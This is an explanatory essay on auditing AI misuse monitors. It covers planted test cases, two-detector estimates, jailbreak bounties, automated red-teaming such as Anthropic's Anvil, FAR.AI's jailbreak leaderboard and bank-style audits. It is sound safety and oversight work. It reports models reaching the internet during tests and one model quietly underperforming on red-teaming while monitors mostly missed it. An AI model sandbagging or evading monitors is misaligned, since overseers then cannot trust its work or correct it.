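Planted cases can test every stage of the monitor at once. Suppose the classifier flags 270 of the 300 and reviewers correctly identify 216 of those. The classifier's recall is 90% and the reviewers' is 80%, so the monitor as a whole catches 72%. A company that tested only the classifier would wrongly report that the monitor catches 90%. The test also shows where to spend money, in this case on the reviewers.

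The 300 planted cases have to be varied, because sending one text 300 times tests only one case. Testing whether the monitor catches misuse that builds up over weeks requires planting whole accounts with a history. That takes far more work, and planting 300 such accounts may not be feasible. The results can also be used only to measure recall, because precision depends on the base rate, which the company set when it decided how many cases to plant. Pramod and colleagues left out the F1 score for the same reason, as misuse is common in their benchmark but rare in real life.

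The main weakness is that staff can plant only the kinds of misuse they can imagine. The 1% bound applies to misuse that resembles the 300 planted cases, and criminals have no reason to limit themselves to that. Pramod and colleagues make this point about benchmarks in general. Nobody can list every harmful purpose in advance, so a monitor's score on constructed cases probably overestimates how well it protects against people who invent new ones.

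### Two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. A company can estimate its number of harmful conversations in the same way, using two detectors. Suppose that on one day detector A flags 90 conversations and detector B flags 80, including 72 that A also flagged. Reviewers confirm that all the flagged conversations are harmful.

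B found 72 of A's 90, or 80%. If B is equally good at finding the conversations that A missed, then B's 80 finds are 80% of the total, so the total is 100. In general:

estimated total = A's finds × B's finds ÷ finds in common = 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100

Together they found 98 different conversations (90 + 80 − 72), so about two escaped both.

The calculation needs no random sample of the unflagged traffic and works even when harm is very rare. But it fails if the detectors share blind spots. Suppose there were 150 harmful conversations, and 50 were in classical Chinese, which neither detector could judge. A would still find 90, B would still find 80, and the estimate would still be 100. That estimate implies that the detectors together missed two conversations, when they missed 52.

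The estimate can be too low even when both detectors catch some of the hard cases. Suppose there are 100 easy cases and 100 hard ones, and each detector catches 90% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, for a total of 100. Even if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, they have 81 easy cases and one hard case in common, so the estimate is 100 × 100 ÷ 82, or about 122, when the true total is 200. Whenever the same features make a case hard for both detectors, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

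The estimate can also be too high. If one detector is good at English and the other at Spanish, for example, they will find few of the same cases. In practice, underestimates are the greater worry because companies tend to train their detectors on similar examples. Two detectors that use different evidence, such as the text of conversations and the pattern of payments and logins, should give a better estimate than two language models reading the same text.

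Anthropic has published figures that allow a rough version of this calculation for attacks instead of conversations. They come from Anvil, a system in which many copies of Claude try to get past a model's safeguards. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's technical post, reports that researchers sampled attacks by Anvil and by human testers and had Claude group the methods into 54 strategies. The human testers had found 48 of these and Anvil 36, with 30 found by both. The formula gives 48 × 36 ÷ 30, or about 58 strategies, which would leave about four undiscovered.

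The estimate of four is almost certainly too low. Claude and the human testers have learned from much of the same public writing about jailbreaks, and Anthropic's researchers can give Anvil strategies to start from. Both increase the overlap in what the people and the machine find, which lowers the estimate. The raw counts are more useful because they show that people were still finding things the machine didn't.

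### Look-backs and outside reports

Time improves the evidence. A company can run this year's detector on last year's conversations and calculate:

highest possible recall at the time = cases caught then ÷ (cases caught then + cases found since)

If the monitor caught 90 cases on a day in January, and a better detector run on that day's traffic in July finds eight more, the monitor's recall that day was at most 90 ÷ 98, or about 92%. It may have been lower, because the July detector misses cases too.

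A look-back can find only what the company searches for, in the records it searches. Anthropic's first search for tests in which its models had reached the internet missed one of the four incidents because it relied on an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts. That incident happened in January 2026 and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the first search began only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident on 21 July. These cases involved models misbehaving in tests, not criminal users, but a search for past misuse could fail in the same way.

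Look-backs also depend on what the company has kept. Anthropic keeps flagged business conversations much longer than the rest. This makes sense for investigating known offenders, but a look-back requires the unflagged conversations, because all the misses are among them. A company could keep a small random sample of those for a year under strict access controls, though this would mean some loss of privacy for people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong.

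Outside reports are especially useful because they don't depend on the company's own ability to recognise misuse. Suppose police and victims report 20 cases to the company in a year, and its monitor had already flagged 14 of them. Its estimated recall would be 70%, with a plausible range of about 46% to 88%.

But these 20 cases aren't typical. Outsiders mostly hear about misuse that succeeded, so the figure leaves out attempts the monitor blocked and may make recall look worse than it is. Outsiders also hear far more about some harms, such as scam messages, than about others, such as malware. By the time a report arrives, the harm has usually happened.

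### What do hours without a success show?

In red-teaming and bug bounties, people deliberately look for misuse that the monitor misses. A success proves that a weakness exists, but it is much harder to interpret a failure to find one.

If successes came at a steady rate, the formula for random samples would apply to hours as well:

highest plausible successes per hour = 3 ÷ hours without a success

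Cunningham and colleagues reported that more than 1,700 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak of Anthropic's latest classifiers, which implies at most about one success per 570 hours. Ten attackers working full time could put in 570 hours in about a week and a half, so even taken at face value, the result doesn't rule out a quick success by a small, determined team.

The number of hours spent red-teaming shouldn't be taken at face value, because one person's hour isn't equivalent to another's. Anthropic's first version of these classifiers is an example. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* describes a bug bounty in which about 185 people spent roughly 3,000 hours over two months trying to get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, despite a $15,000 reward. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a one-week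 public challenge with eight questions and 339 participants. Four teams earned rewards, and one got through all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The questions differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but anyone who had extrapolated from the 3,000 hours would have overestimated how well the classifiers would hold up.

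What testers find depends on their access as well as their skill. Anthropic has let US and UK government testers try safeguards before release and compare versions of a model with full, partial and no protection. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits this deeper access with more sophisticated discoveries. A tester who sees only a refusal can't tell whether the classifier or the model caused it. Tests with full access can help Anthropic's staff locate a weakness, but the results of 100 hours of such testing are a poor guide to what an outsider would achieve in 100 hours without that access.

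The rules of a bounty also determine what it leaves untested. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a bounty for universal jailbreaks of classifiers that guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone who wants an answer to one question doesn't need a universal jailbreak, and a fraudster doesn't need to get past those classifiers at all. Such bounties also don't test the silent flags, the reviewers or the bans.

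Old results lose their value whenever the company changes the model or the classifier. A more capable model, for example, may understand a coded question that its predecessor couldn't. In its 2025 case for its biological safeguards, Anthropic relied partly on human red-teaming of earlier classifier versions and conceded that the safeguards' effectiveness could change. Attackers change too, and once somebody publishes a new technique, thousands of people can use it without repeating the hours it took to discover.

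### Automated red-teaming against human testers

A company could repeat its red-teaming after every change if it automated most of the work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants combined. The test, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty findings. Anthropic met the goal with a method called Anvil on 6 October 2026, ahead of its 1 January 2027 deadline.

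The comparison paired each of eight questions about biological weapons from the bounties with each of three generations of classifiers that Anthropic had used in its products, making 24 combinations. For each combination, Anthropic compared Anvil's best jailbreak with the best that people had submitted between 20 April and 11 September. Anvil's was more serious in 23 combinations and equally serious in the other, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*. Anvil needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

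In one of the bounties, human testers worked for 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions, with weaker ones for three others. If Anthropic had relied on that bounty alone, it would have concluded that its classifiers were much stronger than they were. This is the best evidence so far that a long, mostly unsuccessful search by people can miss serious weaknesses.

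The times aren't a fair measure of effort, since Anvil runs many copies of Claude at once. But its jailbreaks were more serious on average for the same number of requests, so scale wasn't its only advantage. In a separate test on classifiers that stop people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning, Anvil made 435 requests before its first substantial success, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

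The definition of success can greatly change the result. In a test on hacking, outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and protected model and reported getting through in 11. Anthropic rejected nine of these because the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the code. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations under this stricter rule. The rule is sensible for testing one model's safeguards, but a real hacker would be willing to use two models, so the nine rejected attacks are as relevant as the others for estimating how much harm gets through.

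Human testers are still needed alongside Anvil, because they found 18 strategies that it missed. Anvil's performance also depends on the model that runs it, and stronger versions of Claude generally got past the safeguards more often. A failed search could therefore mean that the safeguards are strong, that the attacking model is weak, or that the model wasn't trying. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that one of OpenAI's models underperformed on such work and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. A company can check for this by testing whether the attacking model finds known weaknesses in old classifiers.

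#### Old attacks and new ones

An easier approach is to replay attacks that have worked before, but 智东西's figures on the hidden-reasoning classifiers show how misleading this can be on its own. As Anthropic improved the classifiers, the share of recorded attacks that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, roughly an eightyfold reduction. But Anvil, which adapts its attacks to the responses it gets, needed only about three times as many requests as before. For Claude Opus 5.5, the number of requests at which half of Anvil's sessions succeeded rose from 2,631 to 9,003.

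In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract the reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on one model and from 33.8% to zero on another. Anthropic made other improvements during the same period, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the classifiers. The figures also cover only the attempts that Anthropic recognised.

Fixed attacks are still worth keeping because they quickly show whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. But the number of requests an adaptive attacker needs to get past a safeguard is a more informative measure of its strength than a pass or a fail. A company can track that number from one version to the next, and it doesn't suggest that a system can't be broken just because nobody has broken it yet.

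Red-teaming finds gaps in the monitor, but it can't show how much misuse is going on. After finding a gap, the company has to search its stored conversations to learn whether anyone has used it.

### A measurement schedule

Because the methods fail in different ways, the invented AI service could combine them like this:

| When | What the company does | Failure this would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | Sends an obvious planted case through every route | A classifier that is switched off or was never connected |
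| Every week | Reads 340 conversations from just below the threshold | A threshold that is too high, or gradual rewording by offenders |
| Every week | Reads 770 random unflagged conversations and pools the results each quarter | A common kind of misuse that scores near zero |
| Every month | Plants 100 varied cases of each major harm and pools the results each quarter | Reviewers or classifiers that have become worse at known harms |
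| Every month | Compares two different detectors on high-risk subjects | Misuse that only one of them recognises |
| Before each new model or classifier | Replays old attacks, then runs automated and human red-teaming | Old weaknesses that have returned, and new ways around blocking |
| Every quarter | Runs the latest detector on stored conversations | Past misuse that the company has since learned to recognise |
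| After every outside report | Works out why the monitor missed the case | Harms that nobody at the company was looking for |

Reading the two weekly samples would take about 185 hours, roughly a quarter of the time the service spends reviewing its filtered alerts. If there are several detectors, the below-threshold sample should rotate between them. Staff should fix the sample sizes in advance and record every result, including when they find no misuse, so that nobody can quietly enlarge a sample with favorable results or drop an unfavorable one.

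Suppose confirmed cases halve again. If the monitor also catches fewer planted cases, it has probably got worse. If it catches as many as before, and the below-threshold yield has fallen along with the alerts, the familiar kinds of misuse have probably become less common. But offenders may still have moved to a new method that scores near zero. At 45 conversations a day, the random samples would almost certainly miss it, so the company would have to wait for a red-teamer, a better detector or a victim to find it.

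The whole schedule would miss some misuse. Suppose a small group holds 20 conversations in a year about making a weapon, each harmless on its own, and spreads them over several accounts. A year of weekly random samples would have about a 1 in 4,600 chance of including any of them, and a reviewer who read one would probably see nothing wrong. The group's scores would be too low for below-threshold testing, both detectors might miss it, and no victim could report the group until it used the weapon. Planted accounts and red-teaming can show whether the monitor would catch a plot like this that somebody at the company has thought of, but no method on the list can show how many real ones it has missed.

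## Who should check the monitor, and what can an audit establish?

People who neither built nor run a monitor should check it, and someone outside the company should choose at least some of the tests. An audit can establish fairly reliably that a monitor exists and runs as designed. It can give only a rough estimate of how much misuse the monitor catches, and many audits give none. US banks have had to arrange independent tests for decades, while AI companies in 2026 still mostly assess themselves.

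### How banks divide up the checking

Suppose a bank writes a new scenario to catch suspicious Zelle payments. In a large bank, five groups might check it:

| Who checks | What they do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The monitoring team | Chooses a threshold and tests it on old payments | It judges its own work |
| A separate risk function | Repeats the test and questions the assumptions | It may answer to the same executives |
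| Internal audit | Checks later that both groups did their jobs, and reports to the board | It can't make managers fix anything |
| Outside testers | Do the same work as internal audit, or test particular systems | The bank chooses and pays them |
| The government supervisor | Examines the bank, and can order repairs or impose fines | It relies heavily on the bank's records |

Each weakness has led to failures. TD Bank's internal auditors reported that it had no formal process for introducing scenarios, and a year later it still had none. At U.S. Bank, the employee who managed the monitoring software wrote its supposedly independent validation. Supervisors can be misled too. In July 2026, Swedbank agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information from an investigation, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

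### The duty to test, and how it may change

An independent audit function is one of the four basic parts of the anti-money-laundering programme that US law requires of banks. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed rewriting the programme rules to keep this duty and explain who counts as independent. A bank could use its own staff if they had no part in the work being tested. The officer in charge of the programme and anyone who reports to that officer would generally not qualify. An outside consultant who had trained the bank's staff or helped write its procedures could also have a conflict of interest. An examination by the bank's supervisor would not count as the independent test.

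The proposal's larger change would be to define an "effective" programme as one that a bank has "established", by designing it properly around its risks, and "maintained", by carrying it out in all material respects. A bank with a properly designed programme would face serious action under the programme rule only for a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. FinCEN (2026) also wants banking regulators to consult it before taking some of these actions, and describes the reform as a move away from a "check-the-box" exercise.

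These rules are not yet in force. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and in late October Morrison Foerster still described the whole package as proposed. FinCEN's rule would take effect 12 months after the final version is issued, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity (2026).

The proposal would probably still cover failures like TD Bank's. FinCEN's examples of poor implementation include monitoring systems that miss material volumes or types of transactions, and banks that consistently ignore warnings. A bank that launched a product like Zelle would also have to reconsider its risks and, if necessary, redesign its controls.

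The proposal would do less about a monitor that covers every payment and runs every day but has badly chosen thresholds. FinCEN doesn't want examiners or auditors to substitute their own judgement for a bank's reasonable decisions. A good argument for this is that banks know their customers better than visiting auditors do, and that fear of criticism encourages banks to file useless reports. But choosing a threshold is also a judgement, so an auditor could conclude that the bank chose it by a reasonable process without finding out what the monitor misses.

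The 2011 guidance on statistical models used to fill some of this gap. Its non-binding 2026 replacement still covers comparing a model's results with actual outcomes. But OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes simple rule-based software from its definition of a model, so a basic cash-monitoring scenario may fall outside the guidance. FinCEN, which never adopted the older guidance, shares banks' concern that such guidance may not suit anti-money-laundering work. The banking agencies plan to seek public comment on how banks should manage AI models.

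### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor who visits the company that built the lost-pet scam detector could ask three different questions:

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | A failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the monitor exist as described? | The written policy, the classifier, the threshold and the reviewers' instructions | The company announced a detector but never finished it |
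| Does it run as designed? | Logs from every route to the model, alert queues and records of changes | The detector is off for business customers |
| Does it catch misuse? | Tests with known scams, and searches of conversations that it didn't flag | Scammers who write in Portuguese always get through |

A company can pass the first two and fail the third. Robinhood Crypto, a US cryptocurrency trading business, handled an average of 106,000 transactions a day in September 2019 and monitored them by hand. LexBlog reports that its staff received exception reports only for amounts of $250,000 or more. New York's regulator blamed that threshold for the company filing just two suspicious activity reports during the period under examination. If the staff had carefully reviewed every exception report, an auditor who checked only those reviews would have found nothing wrong.

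Auditors tend to focus on the first two questions, whether a programme exists and whether it runs, partly because the rules require them to. FinCEN's terms "established" and "maintained" correspond closely to these questions. Under its proposal, auditors would focus on whether a programme is effective, but the definition of "effective" does not include how much laundering the programme detects.

The third question also takes much more work to answer. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a procedure is missing, and the company can hardly dispute it. To show that the invented AI service misses no more than 10 harmful conversations a day, reviewers would have to read about 3 million unflagged conversations. A smaller audit would produce a wide range for the number missed, which the company could dispute and the auditor might have to explain. Unless a rule or a client requires an estimate,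 an auditor has little reason to produce one.

The first two questions still matter, because asking them would have exposed most of TD Bank's gaps and the contractors' platforms where Anthropic's biological classifiers never ran. It is also sensible to start with them, because measuring a detector's recall is useful only if the detector is running.

### What certification has changed in New York

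New York went further than federal law with its Part 504 regulation, which applies to banks and other financial firms that the state licenses. Each firm must submit a statement on its transaction monitoring by 15 April every year, as either a board resolution or a senior officer's finding. It must keep the supporting records for five years, according to New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding*.

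The rules behind the statement are more specific than the federal ones. According to Crisil, an analytics company, a firm must document its detection settings, record changes to rules and thresholds, test the system end to end, and keep analysing whether its controls are still relevant. The signers state that they have reviewed the necessary documents and taken all necessary steps to confirm compliance, and that, to the best of their knowledge, the programme complies.

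New York's original draft required the chief compliance officer to certify compliance personally and mentioned criminal penalties for a false statement, according to Mondaq's *NYS Department of Financial Services Outlines Requirements for Transaction Monitoring*. After serious objections, the state dropped both provisions from the final rule and let the board or a senior officer sign instead. This may have assigned responsibility better, since a compliance officer can know about a gap without having the budget to close it.

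In two cases, the duty to certify didn't stop firms from certifying inadequate systems. Robinhood Crypto certified compliance despite the weaknesses described above. The head of anti-money laundering at Robinhood Financial, an affiliate, acknowledged that the crypto business didn't comply with Part 504, according to Paul, Weiss' *NY DFS Announces First Crypto Enforcement Action Against Robinhood Crypto*. The regulator fined the business $30 million in 2022 for this and other failures. The regulator's position is that firms should certify only if their programmes comply fully, according to FX News Group's *Robinhood Crypto fined $30M by NYDFS for Bank Secrecy / AML issues*.

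The other case concerns Shinhan Bank America, a New York subsidiary of a Korean bank. In 2020 it agreed with the regulator to repair its programme, but it certified compliance before finishing the repairs. In September 2023 three agencies fined the bank a total of $25 million, according to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*. The regulator used the unfinished repair plans as evidence that the certification was wrong.

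Certification has therefore given New York an additional violation to punish and a record of who vouched for the system. Whether it has improved detection is unknown. These cases can't show how many other firms found and fixed a gap because someone was nervous about signing. They also offer little evidence on whether certification deters individuals, since the companies paid the penalties. FinCEN did fine U.S. Bank's former risk officer, but that fine did not depend on a certificate.

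A similar statement from an AI company would be more useful if it had to list the monitor's known gaps and a deadline for closing each one. Every large monitor has faults, so people who must declare full compliance are tempted to sign a false statement or avoid looking for faults.

### How AI companies make their own case

When Anthropic first released models with its biological-weapons safeguards in May 2025, it published the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the safeguards were good enough. The report is a redacted version of an internal document. It describes the dangers the company considered, the safeguards, and the test results with their limitations.

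Anthropic had promised to make its models "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them. It interpreted this as putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely paths to a weapon, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. Its main analysis excluded attackers who need only a little help from a model. An auditor who measured the safeguards against Anthropic's reading would accept both the interpretation and the exclusion without testing them.

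An auditor could check whether the classifiers Anthropic deployed were as robust as the ones it had tested. In the public challenge described earlier, everyone who answered all eight questions needed at least 33 hours. But the classifiers that Anthropic then deployed were smaller and had a lower target for false alarms, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust.

Anthropic intended to run its slower monitoring classifiers on traffic from its bug bounty, to measure how often they flagged people who had got past the blocking. Anthropic knows that bounty hunters are trying to break its safeguards, so any successful attack that the classifiers fail to flag is a definite miss. An auditor should ask how often the classifiers flagged these attacks.

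Outside review is mostly optional, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not review the report that revealed the company's contractor gap. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, developers measure safety privately against their own standards, while others publicly and continuously compare models' intelligence and price.

Government institutes do some of the most thorough tests, by agreement with the companies. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* describes two years of such work by his team at the UK AI Security Institute with most leading developers, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-5. The team found universal jailbreaks for every model it tested, but finding them took increasing effort, an improvement that a pass-or-fail result would not have shown.

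US policy has focused more on what models can do. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to adopt a voluntary process for reviewing models before release and to develop a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. Such a test shows how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, but not how easily they fail.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, published *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison that didn't rely on the developers' own tests. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500.

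The researchers wrote 360 harmful requests on five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear and explosive threats, and computer hacking. They first tried each attack on a few requests, and only those that did well moved on to larger tests. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject. To count as a success, a reply had to help with the request, address the attacker's actual goal, and contain enough of the harmful details on a prepared list. The last condition matters because some models now answer dangerous questions with harmless advice, which a cruder test could mistake for a success.

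| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The differences are far too large to be chance. The two stronger models resisted the same attacks, which suggests that the weaker results were avoidable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that every weakness it found has a known defence that other developers already use. The results also varied by subject, which a single overall score would hide. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, points out in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that Grok and Gemini were much harder to break on biology than on the other weapons subjects,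 probably because developers began with biology.

A clean result does not rule out a large number of working attacks. If the 1,000 random attacks were a fair sample of the more than 100 million possible combinations, finding none that worked would still be consistent with about 300,000 working combinations. The test also left out adaptive attacks such as Anvil's. FAR.AI itself calls the test a minimum standard. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

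The counts for the weaker models may be too low. A language model graded the replies, and Timm and colleagues compared its grades with people's on 600 examples. The grader counted only 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% cut-off. The grader missed the most successes in biology, at 33%, so the good results there should be read with some caution.

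The comparison also tests only whether a company's safeguards prevent a harmful reply. It doesn't show whether the company flagged the account, whether a reviewer understood the flag or how soon a ban followed. A developer with weak blocking could have excellent account monitoring, or the reverse. A future comparison could measure some of this by sending attacks from ordinary accounts and recording how long each account stayed open.

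### What the new AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and requires reports of critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will then have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

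SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an annual audit. It also forbids large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, which gives California a power somewhat like New York's over false bank certificates.

Illinois is the first state to require an audit. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will answer the first two questions but may not answer the third.

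The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission is closer to a bank supervisor than any US state regulator is, because it can inspect a model without waiting for the company's auditor.

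These laws focus on catastrophes. Most would cover a monitor for weapons plots, but they probably would not cover the lost-pet scam detector or most monitoring for ordinary fraud.

### Disputes over how to audit

#### Access and privacy

An auditor who reads unflagged conversations is mostly reading those of innocent people. An audit also poses a security risk to the company, because the auditor's notes on thresholds and weaknesses would help an attacker.

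Auditors can do much of the work without reading private conversations. They can send their own test cases through ordinary accounts and count how much traffic the classifiers score. For the rest, they could choose conversations at random and read them on the company's computers, with names removed and every access recorded. The auditors have to choose the sample themselves, because the company could leave out embarrassing cases.

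The auditor would not be able to read some conversations. If business customers keep their records under their own encryption keys, the auditor would need each customer's permission to read them. Customers who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the audit report should give the share of traffic the audit couldn't cover.

#### Publishing the results

FAR.AI named the developers and published their results, but withheld some attacks and sent the full transcripts privately to the affected companies. A ranking could still lead attackers to the weakest model, though they could probably find it anyway, since many of the techniques came from public forums and each attempt costs little. Customers and governments have no other easy way to compare safeguards, and a poor public result gives a developer a stronger reason to improve.

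Companies also disagree about which findings are serious. Gleave says that when FAR.AI reported what it considered a high-severity jailbreak to one developer, the developer replied that fixing it was "not on our roadmap", while another developer treated the same kind of finding as its top priority. A shared severity scale would make published results easier to compare and stop a developer from improving its record by calling every finding minor.

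#### Who pays

An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. FinCEN's independence test deals with people who helped build the programme, but not with the influence of the fee. A regulator could choose the auditor and bill the company, or require a company to change auditors every few years. The auditor should also send its findings directly to the board and the regulator, so that managers can't edit them first, as U.S. Bank's compliance chief edited a presentation.

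Government testers aren't paid by the company they test, but they may depend on its consent for access. A nonprofit can publish without the company's permission, but it can usually test only what an ordinary customer sees. Since each kind of tester has a different weakness, a company that poses serious risks should be tested by more than one kind.

#### Fixed standards and fast updates

An annual audit can be out of date before anyone reads it. FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks on biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 was more vulnerable to random attacks overall.

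A published standard also lets developers train against the test. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks change, and it rewrote public jailbreaks because developers often block their exact wording. An auditor could keep some test cases secret and replace them each year.

The parts of a system that change slowly need a different audit schedule from the parts that change quickly. An auditor could examine staffing, exemptions and the update procedure once a year, and run a set of automated attacks on every new model or classifier. The company could then fix a weakness the same day, without waiting for the auditor's approval, as long as it recorded the change and the auditor could test it afterwards.

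### What an auditor would need to see

To judge whether a monitor catches misuse, an auditor would need at least the following:

| Evidence | What the auditor should do with it |
|---|---|
| Billing and computing records for every route to the models | Compare them with the monitor's own records, to find traffic that never reaches it |
| Unflagged conversations | Choose a random sample, plus extra cases from just below the threshold |
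| Ordinary user accounts | Send varied test cases that neither the detectors' builders nor the reviewers know about |
| Whole account histories, including planted ones | Test for misuse that builds up over weeks |
| Past reports from victims, police and other companies | Count how many of the cases the monitor had already flagged |
| All red-teaming and bug-bounty results, including failures | Check how much access and time the testers had, and whether the monitors noticed them |
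| Changes to thresholds, policies and exemptions | Look for changes that reduced alerts without a test of what they would miss |
| Reviewers' decisions and the time they spent | Have other people judge a sample of the same cases without seeing the first answer |
| Cancelled tests and postponed repairs | Ask who made the decision, and why |

The last row is easy to overlook. U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests had given a fairly clear answer to the third question before the bank stopped them, so an auditor who saw only the tests still running would have missed the best evidence the bank had.

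With this material, an auditor could report a separate result for each harm instead of issuing a single certificate for the whole monitor, which would hide how much the results differ. For fraud, the auditor might report that the monitor caught 216 of 300 test cases and so probably catches between 67% and 77% of similar attempts. For a weapons plot spread over several accounts, the auditor might report that the monitor caught three of five planted plots, and that five plots are too few to support a useful percentage.
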